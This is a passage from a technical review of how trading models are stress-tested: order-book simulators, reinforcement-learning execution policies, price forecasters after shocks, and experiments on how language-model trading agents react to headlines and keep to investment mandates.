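To test an execution model, the tester inserts the model's orders at the third step and adds them to the history. If the software leaves them out of the history, they still use up buy orders in the book, but the generator does not react to them. The matching engine also limits what can be tested. M3's engine adds up all orders at the same price and ignores the sequence in which they arrived, so it cannot test a model that makes its profit by waiting in a queue.

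Both teams imposed stress by adding orders on one side. Zhang and colleagues took sequences that M3 had already generated and replaced each new sell order with 5, 10 or 20 copies, so an order for 200 shares became orders for as many as 4,000. The price fell further with each increase, though less than in proportion, and copying buy orders raised it in the same way. However, M3 did not receive the extra orders as input, so nobody in the simulated market reacted to them. The test shows how a matching engine handles a surge of sell orders, and resembles the altered replays of the previous section more than a live crisis. The simulated buy orders also stayed in place, whereas most buy orders disappeared in 2010.

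Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues inserted buy or sell orders into TradeFM's simulated market at ten times the recorded frequency. The price rose when they added buy orders and fell when they added sell orders. They showed this for one stock, averaged over ten runs, and they write that TradeFM's usefulness for stress testing still needs validation.

### Can a generator produce a crisis it has never seen?

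A generator may be able to simulate a crash by combining familiar pieces in new ways, since a crash consists largely of ordinary orders in an unusual sequence. Because TradeFM measures prices from the current mid-price, a long run of ordinary-looking sales can push the price down by any amount. The distances between its simulated and real orders also stayed stable from January to September 2025, a more volatile period than the 2024 data it was trained on. However, these are monthly figures, so one violent hour has very little effect on them.

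The way generators encode orders makes ordinary trading more accurate but extremes less so. TradeFM puts every value beyond the 99th percentile into a single bin. If the cutoff for sell orders were 1 per cent from the mid-price, orders 2 and 20 per cent away would go into the same bin. M3 clips its features at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles and measures prices from the day's opening price, so it can hardly place orders further from the open than nearly all those in its training data.

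Limited memory is another weakness. M3 works with sequences of 1,024 orders, about three minutes of trading in an average share in its data. After that, the early part of a crash drops out of the model's input but the snapshot of the calm opening book remains, so only the recent orders indicate that the book has since emptied. TradeFM's software also lowers the probability of orders that have already occurred, a common way to stop language models from repeating themselves. In a panic, many similar sell orders follow one another, so this setting may suppress the pattern the tester wants to reproduce.

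Even a perfect generator would produce crises only as often as they occur in its data. If one day in a thousand contains a collapse, 100 simulated days have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) addresses this with a generator that takes the future state of the market as an input, so a tester can simulate on demand how the book would evolve under rare conditions, such as high volatility and low liquidity. The result is still a guess if those conditions go beyond anything in the data, and fixing the future volatility in advance may leave the model under test with little influence over it.

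A generator can probably simulate stronger versions of pressures found in its training data, such as heavy selling into a thinning book. But that data doesn't show what happens when most market makers leave at once. A written rule for that case is cruder, but its assumptions are at least visible.

### How to score realism

Most evaluations begin with stylised facts. Testers check that extreme returns are frequent, that volatility clusters, that the distribution of returns comes closer to normal over longer intervals, and that successive returns are almost uncorrelated.

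Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. It is the average fourth power of the returns' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. One-minute returns had a kurtosis of 20 in M3's test data and 30 in its simulations. Two simpler simulators were further from the real figure. One that draws orders at random produced a kurtosis of 55, and a Hawkes process, in which each order temporarily makes others more likely, produced 49.

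A good score on one quantity can hide a weakness in another. TradeFM's returns over ten seconds are much closer to real ones than those of a Hawkes process, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.013 against 0.039. But its spreads are less realistic than the Hawkes process's, and by Wasserstein distance they are less realistic than even the random simulator's (0.400 against 0.375). An execution model pays the spread on every market order, so realistic spreads may matter more than realistic returns when testing one.

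The Bitcoin simulator produces crashes but greatly understates the extremes of the real market. Its kurtosis was 29, compared with 8,582 in the crash data. Part of the gap arises because the real figure covers only periods around crashes, while the simulated one includes quiet runs. Pham and colleagues also attribute the gap to the simulator's design. Prices move in proportion to net order flow, which is the sum of many small independent decisions and is therefore close to normally distributed. Traders keep their settings for the whole run and do not copy each other, so a mass withdrawal is unlikely. The checks on the language model's proposals also removed the most extreme ones.

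None of these scores measures what happens when a new trader arrives. For that, testers use an impact curve, which relates the size of a large order to the resulting price change. In real markets it roughly follows the square-root law, which has the same form as the impact charge in the replays of the 2020 crash:

I(Q) = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

Here Q is the order's size, V the daily volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant of about 0.5.

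Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues measured this curve in five generators trained on US shares in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (2026). They inserted 100 small orders in the same direction, spaced to make up a tenth of all market orders. They then repeated each run with the inserted orders hidden from the generator, so they still used up buy or sell orders in the book but could not influence later orders. The hidden orders moved the price about a tenth as far as the visible ones, so most of the impact came from what the generators had learned about other traders' reactions.

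The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5, which makes large orders too expensive relative to small ones. An order ten times as large should move the price 3.2 times as far, but it moves the price 4.3 times as far with an exponent of 0.63 and 16 times as far with an exponent of 1.21.

M3 came closer, with 0.53 for purchases and 0.52 for sales, in a test where the generator's input did include the orders. The largest, 1 per cent of a day's volume in five minutes, was about half of what normally trades in that time. But the test measured impact only at the moment of the last order, so it doesn't show any recovery afterwards.

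In real markets, an order's price impact falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times that duration. Nigmatulin and colleagues found no such recovery in any of the five generators. They tentatively attribute this to the generators' short memory. Such models typically train on 500 messages at a time, while building up one large order in the shares of the chipmaker AMD takes about 40,000. The five generators belong to one family, so other designs may do better.

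### Why two realistic simulators can disagree

Stylised facts describe a market before the model under test starts trading in it. An unchanged replay of real market data matches them perfectly but does not react to the model's orders. Two simulators can therefore have the same realism score even though the same model passes in one and fails in the other.

Take two markets, A and B, in which each sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by 2 cents. In A the price recovers within a minute, and in B it never does. In calm conditions, a model sells 10,000 shares in ten sales, one a minute. When volatility rises, the model makes all ten sales within a few seconds.

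| | Extra cost in A | Extra cost in B |
|---|---|---|
| One sale a minute | $0 | $900 |
| All ten at once | $900 | $900 |

The $900 comes from the sales starting 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 cents below the original price, an average of 9 cents. Rushing is therefore an expensive mistake in A, but in B it costs nothing extra and ends the risk of waiting, so a tester would call it sensible. The generators in the benchmark behave like B, so a firm that trained an execution model in one of them could teach it to rush.

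Calibration can leave the same kind of gap in an agent-based simulator. Suppose volatility never exceeded 0.3 per cent on the days used for calibration. A simulator whose market makers withdraw at 0.4 per cent fits those days as well as one whose market makers withdraw at 0.8 per cent, because volatility never reached either threshold. If the model's selling lifts volatility to 0.5 per cent, the market crashes only in the first simulator. More data from calm days would not help to choose between the two simulators.

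The tester should therefore vary the settings that cannot be estimated reliably from the data and report the values at which the test result changes. "The model triggers a crash if market makers withdraw below 0.6 per cent" is more useful than a pass in one simulator, because traders can debate whether 0.6 per cent is plausible.

### Choosing a simulator

| | Agent-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
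| Control | The tester can change one rule, such as when market makers withdraw | The tester can add orders or, in some designs, request a type of market |
| Realism | Depends on the written rules; extremes may be too mild | Close to real order flow on ordinary days; unproven in crises |
| Cost | Cheap to run, often slow to calibrate | Expensive to train and to run many times |
| Explanation | The tester can inspect every trader's rule and state | The tester sees the orders but not the reasons for them |

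Training TradeFM took about three weeks on three high-end graphics processors. Testing a generator also takes computing power. Measuring its impact curve for AMD stock alone requires 1,024 runs in each direction with about 40,000 messages each, or some 80 million messages in total. Faster matching engines help with both kinds of simulator. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) notes that JAX-LOB, an early one that runs on graphics processors, can process either recorded orders or those of simulated traders. Nigmatulin and colleagues built their benchmark on JAX-LOB.

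Pham and colleagues wrote the rules of their simulated market, so they knew how crashes arise in it. But when they ran two standard methods for finding causes on the results of their 500 runs, the methods recovered only part of the mechanism. A tester who wants to know why a simulated market crashed should check the log to see which trader withdrew and when, then confirm the answer by rerunning the simulation with the same seed and that trader forced to stay.

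A generator probably gives the better estimate of everyday trading costs for a model that mostly trades in normal conditions, provided that someone has checked the generator's price impact and recovery. An agent-based market is the safer choice for simulating a crisis, because the tester can inspect its assumptions and deliberately make them worse.

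## Experiments on execution and forecasting models

A reinforcement-learning execution policy depends on a simulator for both training and testing. If the simulator models crises inaccurately, the policy learns from those inaccuracies.

### How an execution policy learns

De Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, trained such policies on minute-by-minute data from US shares in 2022. Each training episode is one order, with a deadline up to a full trading day away. The simulator then repeats four steps every minute:

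1. It gives the policy the current state as 13 numbers, including the price, trading volume, time left, unsold quantity and recent volatility.
2. The policy chooses one of nine actions, from pausing to trading at twice the baseline rate.
3. The simulator executes the trade at the recorded price for that minute, worsened by an estimate of market impact that fades with time.
4. It returns a reward, which is lower when the trade is expensive, strays from the baseline schedule or leaves more of the order unfinished.

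The training algorithm compares the rewards that followed each action with the usual rewards from that state. It makes actions that did better than usual more likely, but limits how much one update can change the policy.

De Witt and Pakkanen trained policies on orders from January to September and tested them on 4,900 orders worth $21 billion from October to December. The best policy had an average shortfall of 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). A schedule that followed the usual daily pattern of volume averaged 5.23, and one that traded equal amounts every minute averaged 7.01. A baseline that picked its actions at random averaged only 3.77, so almost half of the improvement over the volume schedule required no learning. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1 basis points, so the best policy's lead over the random baseline may be due to chance.

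### What volatility can break

A crisis can put the policy in states that did not occur in training. De Witt and Pakkanen's network uses the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs: tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(9) is almost exactly 1. A signal three times as strong as any in training may therefore barely change the decision.

The reward can also become unsuitable when market conditions change. Suppose it deducts 5 cents for every share left unsold at the deadline. In a calm market, selling the last shares costs 2 cents each, so the policy learns to sell them all. In a crash, selling them costs 20 cents each, so the same reward favors leaving them unsold, even if the client wanted to sell at any price. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) builds the Almgren–Chriss trade-off between cost and risk into the reward, but this helps only if the volatility and impact figures are updated as the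 market changes.

In de Witt and Pakkanen's simulator, price impact depends on the policy's share of trading volume, and the impact settings are fixed for each stock. If volume rises fivefold, the policy can sell five times as much at the same percentage impact. Training in the simulator therefore doesn't teach the policy that heavy volume can coincide with an almost empty order book, as it did in May 2010.

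Waiting for a better price is another strategy that works in calm markets. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) tests it on a Bitcoin sale. The seller can trade at once or post a limit order and wait for up to 20 snapshots of the order book, after which any unfilled order becomes a market order. A forecasting model simulates 100 possible futures, and the seller takes the option with the lowest average shortfall. For example, if waiting saves 2 cents a unit when the order fills and costs 5 cents when it does not, a 90 per cent chance of a fill gives the seller an average gain of 1.3 cents. If a crash cuts that chance to 40 per cent and raises the cost of failure to 40 cents, the seller loses about 23 cents on average. If the model still predicts that buyers will return, the seller will keep choosing to wait.

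### Trained in one market, tested in another

Few experiments train an execution policy in one volatility or liquidity regime and test it in another. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) has one of the clearest designs. It trains two learning agents to sell the same asset at almost no volatility, tests them at a level ten million times higher, and then does the reverse. The impact settings stay the same throughout, so the experiment isolates volatility but does not include a thinning order book.

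The choice of baseline also affects what a test can show. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) examines whether a policy can learn a robust way to execute an order without knowing how market impact works. Its baseline sells equal amounts at regular intervals, which is the best schedule for a risk-neutral trader when volatility is constant and impact is linear. This baseline is easier to beat in a stressed market because it cannot react to changing conditions.

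A policy may also fail because it learned badly. To check for this, *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) first trained a policy in a market with fixed impact, where the optimal strategy is known, and confirmed that the policy found it. The researchers then replaced the fixed impact with market makers who respond strategically. When the policy departed from the known solution, they could attribute the change to the new market rather than to a failure of the learning algorithm.

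De Witt and Pakkanen divided orders into nine groups by the share's volatility and usual trading volume, then evolved a specialist policy for each group by making small random changes to their best general policy. After 128,000 candidates, they tested each specialist on later orders from its own group. The specialist for high volatility and medium volume cost 10.3 per cent less than the general policy, but the one for high volatility and low volume cost 30.2 per cent more, which they attribute to overfitting on sparse data.

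These percentages are probably misleading. Working backwards from the published costs gives the general policy the same cost, about 1.62 per cent, in all nine groups. The comparison therefore seems to use the general policy's average over all orders instead of its cost in each group. Volatile, rarely traded shares are expensive for any policy to sell, so the specialist may have done no worse on them than the general policy would have. Settling this would require running both policies on the same orders.

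The experiment also provides little evidence about the outcomes a firm fears most. The simulator is designed to complete every order, so it cannot show how much a policy would leave unsold in a crash. De Witt and Pakkanen removed pathological orders and capped results at the 1st and 99th percentiles. In a test of 4,900 orders, this cap makes roughly the worst 49 look no worse than the next one. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting tail outcomes and the probability of a fill as well as average shortfall. It warns that a policy with a better average may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk.

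*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) trained market-making models on spells of one-sided trading that lasted about 60 market orders, of which 20 to 80 per cent came from buyers. It then varied the typical length from 15 to 240 orders. If 80 per cent of the orders were sales, a market maker that filled every order would end a spell of 60 orders with 36 more units than it started with, and a spell of 240 with 144 more. In the longer spell, ordinary orders add up to an unusually large position.

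Over 100 paired runs at each spell length, algorithm A earned less as the spells grew longer and eventually lost money, while algorithm B remained profitable. When the length varied from spell to spell, B still made money on average, but its worst results got worse. They worsened again when successive spells tended to run in the same direction. A pass mark based only on average profit would not have revealed this decline.

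### Price forecasters after a shock

Many trading systems use a forecaster to predict the next price move from the order book. Testing one under stress is easier than testing an execution policy because a forecast doesn't move the market. But real data do not label the moment at which conditions changed, so Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *DSLOB*, created a synthetic dataset that does. In the ABIDES simulator, they shocked the share value that some traders observed, at a random time and in a random direction, and made those traders arrive more often afterwards. They trained three forecasters on data without shocks and then measured their errors:

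| Forecaster | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB, built for order books | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| AdaRNN, built for changing data | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The best forecaster in calm conditions became the worst after a large shock. AdaRNN's steadiness is less impressive because it was the least accurate of the three to begin with. If the prices were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a model that always predicted the average would also score about 1.

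Cao and colleagues treat the shock as covariate shift, meaning that only the inputs change. That is doubtful, because the shock also changes how traders act on what they see, so the same order book may lead to a different price. The forecasting models therefore probably faced some concept drift as well.

*LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023) used real data to test 15 deep-learning forecasters. Most had been developed on ten days of trading in five Finnish companies from 2010. The researchers retrained them on data for six US shares from July 2021, and again on data for the same shares from February 2022, when the crisis over Ukraine had raised volatility. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of its signals that are right with the share of real price moves it predicts, fell from about 83 per cent on the Finnish data to 61 per cent in 2021 and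 59 per cent in 2022.

Between the two US periods, 13 of the 15 models got worse, and the average score across all 15 fell by 1.8 points. The researchers suspect volatility was responsible. They retrained every model for each period, so the result suggests that volatile markets are harder to learn, not that a model trained in July would have failed in February. Scores fell much further when the researchers moved to a different market.

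More recently, *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasting models a component that estimates a range for the next price move and uses the outcomes of recent forecasts to adapt to current conditions. In tests on seven cryptocurrencies in the first half of February 2026, ranges meant to contain the real outcome 68 per cent of the time did so about that often. Acting only on the most confident tenth of forecasts raised the F1 score for direction by 0.11 to 0.15.

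Good average coverage can hide failure in a crisis. If the ranges are right 68 per cent of the time on ordinary days but only 20 per cent during a crash that takes up 1 per cent of the test, overall coverage is still 67.5 per cent. Edward Manoharan and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are known to deteriorate when data shift. Their component should adapt fairly quickly, since one window of 512 events lasts about 3 to 13 seconds in their markets. But when a crash starts, all the component's recent examples predate the crash.

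Extreme moves are harder to forecast. In *Volatility-Aware Extreme Event Detection in High-Frequency Financial Markets* (2026), models did little better than chance on Bitcoin data when fewer than 2 per cent of observations counted as extreme. They did much better when the definition also included periods of high volatility. Part of this gain may come from the task being easier, because volatility tends to persist and models can often predict it from recent volatility.

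### Noticing stress and acting well in it

A trading system can fail in a crisis by recognising it too late or by responding badly. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) address late recognition in *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books*. They point out that common warning signs, such as short-term volatility, change only after stress has begun, and they propose a detector for the build-up that precedes it. The detector outperformed the standard methods, including CUSUM, in the settings they evaluated. Their market model assumes that such a build-up exists, so the detector's advantage may disappear when a crisis starts with unexpected news.

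*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, May 2026) assessed detection and response separately in a system that predicts the next day's prices for 20 large US shares. A detector labels each day normal or unusual. The system then blends the forecasts of two networks, one for each kind of day, and a reinforcement-learning controller adjusts the detector's threshold and the blend.

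Three language models, GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read logs of 200 unaltered five-day episodes from 2011 to 2016. They scored six aspects of the system's decisions from 1 to 5. GPT 5.4's average scores for four of them were:

| | Low volatility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the regime | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Adapting to change | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Calibrating risk | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
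| Recovering from errors | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

In one episode the VIX rose from 18 to 29. On the third day it was above 25, but the system still gave 75 per cent of the weight to the network for normal days. It cut this to 42 per cent the next day. A firm would remedy this by changing the response rules, as a better crisis detector would not help much.

The difference between the two declines is less certain than it looks in the table. Detection fell by 0.8 points and risk calibration by 1.3. The gap of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.26 if the scores are independent, so it is just small enough that it could be due to chance. The judges also saw the VIX and were told to penalise aggressive systems when the index was high. A system that never changed its settings could therefore score well in calm markets and badly in volatile ones.

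Al Ridhawi and colleagues checked the judges by corrupting one aspect of the logs at a time. When they removed the adjustment for volatility, the risk score fell by 1.7 points and the others by only 0.3 on average, so the judges can spot a large fault. Smaller faults are harder to spot. Agreement between judges was lowest for risk calibration, at 0.74 on a scale where 0.80 counts as reliable, and no human experts scored the same episodes. In the example above, GPT 5.4 gave a 2 and Gemini a 3 because they disagreed about whether a day's delay was acceptable, which a written reference policy would have settled in advance.

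The overall score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 trading days. But if high volatility lowers both, they can be correlated even when the judges add no information. Measuring the correlation within each volatility band would be more convincing.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its design specifies 70 low-, 90 medium- and 40 high-volatility episodes, but the results list 82, 74 and 44. It reports that all three judges gave error recovery a default score of 3 in 82 low-volatility episodes, but the table shows an average of 3.3 for those episodes. The scores are best used to choose which decisions to inspect, not to decide whether a model passes.

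### Training on stressed markets

The main fix is to train models under stressed conditions. With domain randomisation, the simulator draws new market settings for each episode, so the policy cannot rely on one set of costs. *SAiFE-gym* (2026) applies this to an agent that supplies liquidity to a cryptocurrency exchange whose prices follow a formula. The simulator varies volatility and the amount of random trading, neither of which the agent can observe directly. The paper compares this agent with one trained under fixed settings.

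If the simulator draws volatility and liquidity independently, only one episode in 100 falls in the worst tenth of both, although the two usually worsen together in a crisis. The designer should therefore draw them jointly, but still include some episodes in which only volatility rises. Otherwise the policy will learn to treat every volatile market as illiquid.

Robust training prepares the policy for the worst market within a chosen range. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, argue that this range should be asymmetric because a trader's own purchases push prices up and sales push them down. Their method achieved better Sharpe ratios than the alternatives and still performed well as trade sizes grew. These results are more direct evidence about market impact than about crises.

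Preparing for stress usually makes a policy worse in calm markets. The Almgren–Chriss formula gives an idea of the price when volatility triples and impact stays the same. The extra costs below include the penalty for risk and are relative to the best schedule for each market:

| Schedule | Sold by half time | Extra cost in calm | Extra cost under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for calm | 56% | 0% | 22% |
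| Compromise (κT = 2) | 68% | 7% | 6% |
| Best for stress | 79% | 31% | 0% |

The compromise has a lower average cost than the calm schedule only if more than about one in six orders is executed in the stressed market. Real crises are far rarer, so a firm that trains for them accepts a higher average cost, mainly to protect itself against large losses.

A policy that can tell volatile markets from calm ones doesn't need to compromise between them. Al Ridhawi and colleagues retrained their controller with a penalty whenever the judges gave it a low score, then tested it without further training on data from 2017 to 2025. Its forecast errors fell by 17.3 per cent in volatile episodes and by 7.8 per cent in calm ones. These results don't depend on the judges' scores for the new version, but they need replication because the retrained system reportedly predicted the direction of the next day's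 price correctly 74 per cent of the time, which would be extraordinary for large US shares.

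## Experiments on language-model trading agents

A language-model agent needs no training before a test. The tester writes a prompt that describes the market and asks for a decision. Changing one line and asking again shows how much that line affects the decision. In September 2026, Wang and Saxena used this method in FARSIGHT to chart how three models respond to falling prices and bad news.

### A grid of market states

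The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt described one moment: a stock, its prices over the last five minutes, and a holding of 300 shares with its entry price and current profit or loss. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold, and could own at most 600 shares. Four things varied:

- the price change over the last five minutes, with nine values from −6 to +6 per cent
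- the news, which was either absent or an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts
- the position, which the account had either just bought or already held at a 3 per cent loss
- the stock, which was Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil

This gives 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 snapshots. Each model answered every snapshot three times at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness.

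With the headline, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100 per cent. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, whatever the price did. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases after a 6 per cent fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini bought after some falls in up to 67 per cent of cases when the position was new, but sold in up to 33 per cent when it was losing money.

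Such a grid isolates how each input affects the model's response to stress. Varying the price change while holding news and position fixed shows whether a falling price alone makes the model sell. Comparing the two positions shows whether the entry price matters. A trader who cares only about future returns should ignore the price paid for the shares, but one with a stop-loss rule should not. The prompt did not specify a policy on this, so the grid cannot show which models behaved correctly.

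### What nine answers can support

Wang and Saxena pooled the three stocks, so each of the 36 market states has nine answers. DeepSeek's 89 per cent is eight answers out of nine, and the 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from 52 to almost 100 per cent. Even nine sales out of nine would be consistent with a true rate of 66 per cent. Two states usually have to differ by five or six answers before chance is an unlikely explanation. The grid can therefore show that DeepSeek often sells a losing position after a steep fall, but not exactly how large a fall it takes for DeepSeek to start selling.

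These intervals also assume nine independent answers, but the test asked about three stocks three times each. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, nine answers provide no more information than three, and the lower limit for a unanimous result drops to 29 per cent. The headline rates are more reliable because each is based on 162 answers.

Wang and Saxena checked the effect of sampling error by redrawing the nine answers at random and feeding the results into simulated markets with hundreds of agents. In one setting with Gemini agents, the share of runs that ended in a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The check still understates the uncertainty, because redrawing produces no variation when all nine answers are identical.

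### How much the wording matters

To test whether the models reacted only to the SEC story, Wang and Saxena gave DeepSeek and Luna reports of a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation instead. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each headline and prompt, and Luna in at least 20.

Luna held far more often on two other stories, which were false reports of explosions at the White House and the Pentagon. It held in 318 of 324 answers, and 307 of those answers said that the news needed confirmation. But it always sold on a fake press release from 2000 about Emulex, a US technology company. A firm that tested only the explosion stories would conclude that Luna waits for confirmation, even though Luna usually sold on the SEC report, which gave no source. Memory may explain part of the difference, as it seems to for Gemini and the renamed White House hoax.

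The role assigned in the prompt also changes how the models respond. One version of the prompt imitated a trading firm, with analysts who summarised the market and a risk manager who urged the trader to protect capital. With this prompt and no headline, the models sold in four or five of 27 cases, whereas Luna never sold in 162 such cases with the plain prompt.

In another test, a sentence added to the prompt described the investor as a buy-and-hold saver, momentum trader, value investor, conservative retiree or day trader. Averaged over the five descriptions, sales after the SEC headline fell from 100 to 67 per cent for DeepSeek and from 77 to 53 per cent for Luna, because the savers and value investors held. Luna also began to sell on falling prices when the investor was described as a momentum trader. Its indifference to prices therefore depended on both the model and the prompt, so a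 firm needs to run the grid with the exact prompt it plans to use.

### Two hundred days under a mandate

A grid of single decisions cannot show whether an agent keeps to its mandate for months. *FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 models under three mandates, with each model trading one asset for 200 simulated days. The simulator generates the asset's true value and then a price that can depart from it. In the flat market, the price stays close to the value. In the crash, the value declines for 80 days, after which the price drops to about 8 per cent below it. In the bubble, the price follows the value for 80 days and then rises far above it.

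The agents see prices, trading volume, a news score and several indicators, but not the asset's true value. However, the simulator sets earnings at one fifteenth of the true value, so the price-earnings ratio the agents see is 15 times the price divided by the true value. A ratio below 15 means that the asset is undervalued. The agents are not told this, but an agent that worked out the rule could calculate the true value from the price and the ratio.

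The mandates are conservative, balanced and growth-oriented, with target cash shares of 100, 50 and 20 per cent. In the flat market, the mandate-adherence score is the average distance between the actual cash share Cₜ and the target C\* over T days:

MAS = (1/T) Σ |Cₜ − C\*|

Suppose a conservative agent holds 100, 90, 70 and 60 per cent in cash on four days:

MAS = (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2

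Despite the name, a higher score means worse adherence. Safder and colleagues compared agents that received their mandate once with agents that also received a short reminder after each day's market data:

| Market | Measure | Told once | Reminded daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Adherence score (lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.342 |
| Crash | Largest fall in the portfolio | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions consistent with true value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

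All three differences were statistically significant. In the crash, the gap between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Safder and colleagues call this "mandate salience decay". They argue that as market information accumulates in the agent's context, the text it reads before each decision, the mandate gradually loses influence.

The benefit of reminders depended on the mandate. In the flat market, they improved the adherence of conservative agents in 17 of 18 models and worsened that of growth agents in 16. The growth reminder is an instruction to buy when the trend is up, sell when it breaks and not hesitate. In a market without a trend, an agent that follows it trades on noise, which moves cash away from the 20 per cent target. Reminders also made decisions less consistent with true value in the bubble for 15 models and deepened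 losses in the crash for six.

To test whether any text in the same place would have the same effect, Safder and colleagues replaced the reminder with a legal notice of similar length. They ran this placebo control on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the flat market. The notice changed the scores by less than 0.05, while the real reminder lowered the conservative agent's score by 0.17 and raised the growth agent's by 0.11. The reminder's instructions therefore mattered more than its position in the prompt.

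### Did the mandate decay?

The method section describes the agent without reminders as stateless. Its decision depends only on the system prompt and the current day's observation:

Aₜ ~ P(A | system prompt, observationₜ)

The formula does not include earlier days, so on day 200 the agent reads about as much text as on day 1, with the mandate in the same place. Accumulating context therefore cannot have weakened the mandate, and if the agent's behaviour changes, the cause must be the market or the agent's portfolio. However, an appendix mentions a "session" that starts with the system prompt, which could mean a running conversation. If the code works that way, this objection fails, but there are others.

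First, the reminder added new instructions rather than repeating the system prompt. As printed, the system prompt contains a personality description and a few lines on risk and patience, while instructions such as "avoid volatility" and "chase the big wins" appear only in the reminder. The agents being compared therefore had different instructions.

Neither text contains the target cash share. The conservative prompt describes an agent that prefers index funds, bonds and strong companies, which hardly implies holding 100 per cent cash. When Safder and colleagues instead gave three models a plain numerical target, the conservative agents followed it for 200 days, scoring a perfect 0.000 with or without reminders.

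Some agents also seem to have departed from the target almost immediately. Without reminders, the conservative Sonnet agent had an average score of 0.903 in the flat market, which means it was fully in cash on at most 19 of the 200 days. In an 800-day test, it scored 0.988 without reminders and 0.947 with them. The benefit of reminders was therefore 0.04, down from 0.17 in the shorter test, although it should have grown if the mandate were still losing influence.

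Finally, the 4.4-fold increase could have happened without any change in behaviour. Safder and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in risk-taking would produce a constant gap, but they measure cumulative losses. Suppose one agent puts 80 per cent of its starting money in a share, another puts in 60 per cent, and neither trades again. If the share is down 5 per cent after the first quarter, they have lost 4 and 3 per cent. If it is down 20 per cent after the last quarter, they have lost 16 and 12 per cent, so the gap between them has grown fourfold.

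The experiment shows that adding an instruction alongside the market data can change how an agent trades, for better or worse. To test whether the mandate's influence fades as the history grows, a tester could show the agent the same market and portfolio after a short history and after a long one, each with and without the mandate repeated word for word. If the influence fades, the repetition should help more after the long history.

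### Does drawdown measure panic?

Safder and colleagues use maximum drawdown, the largest fall in a portfolio from a previous peak, to measure panic selling in the crash. But early panic can reduce drawdown. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90 and then to $80. An agent that panics and sells everything at $90 has a drawdown of 10 per cent, while one that holds has a drawdown of 20 per cent. An agent that panics and sells at $80 also has a drawdown of 20 per cent, the same as the agent that held.

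Drawdown depends mainly on how much of the falling asset an agent owned. In the flat market, the reminded agents held 49 per cent of their money in cash, compared with 36 per cent for the others, so they owned about a fifth less of the asset. A similar difference in the crash could explain their smaller losses even if the reminders had no effect on panic.

The published formula for the portfolio's value adds another problem. With starting capital W₀, cash share Cₜ and price Pₜ, it is

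Wₜ = CₜW₀ + (1 − Cₜ)W₀Pₜ/P₀

This formula treats every purchase as if the agent had paid the starting price. If an agent holds only cash and invests it all after a 20 per cent fall, the formula records a 20 per cent loss as soon as it buys. When a fully invested agent sells everything at the bottom, its loss disappears from the calculation. If the code follows the printed formula, the score would reward panic selling and penalise buying at low prices. A more direct measure would compare the share of its holding that the agent sells during the fall with the share that its mandate allows.

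### When the metric decides the verdict

A test can also support opposite conclusions when the accounts are correct. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, May 2026) compared a "risk-aware agent" with a buy-and-hold portfolio in 120 synthetic markets that ranged from calm to crisis. Although the paper is mainly about language models, this agent follows fixed rules based on momentum and news signals. A risk gate, software between the agent and the market, reduces or blocks positions that break its limits.

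| | Extra return over buy-and-hold | Reduction in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 markets | 15.3 points | 24.3 points |
| 30 markets with crisis volatility | 4.9 points | 19.9 points |

In the crisis markets, the reduction in drawdown was clearly significant, but the extra return was not (mean 4.9 points, 95 per cent interval −4.6 to 14.4, p = 0.288). The difference in return had a standard deviation of about 25 points across these markets, so reliably detecting a 4.9-point advantage would require about 200 markets instead of 30. The drawdown result was clearer because the effect was larger and varied about half as much.

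A low drawdown is also easier to achieve, since an agent that holds only cash has no drawdown. The result in the crisis markets is a success for a fund that must preserve capital, but inconclusive for one that must beat the market. The tester should therefore choose the metric based on the fund's mandate when setting the pass marks.

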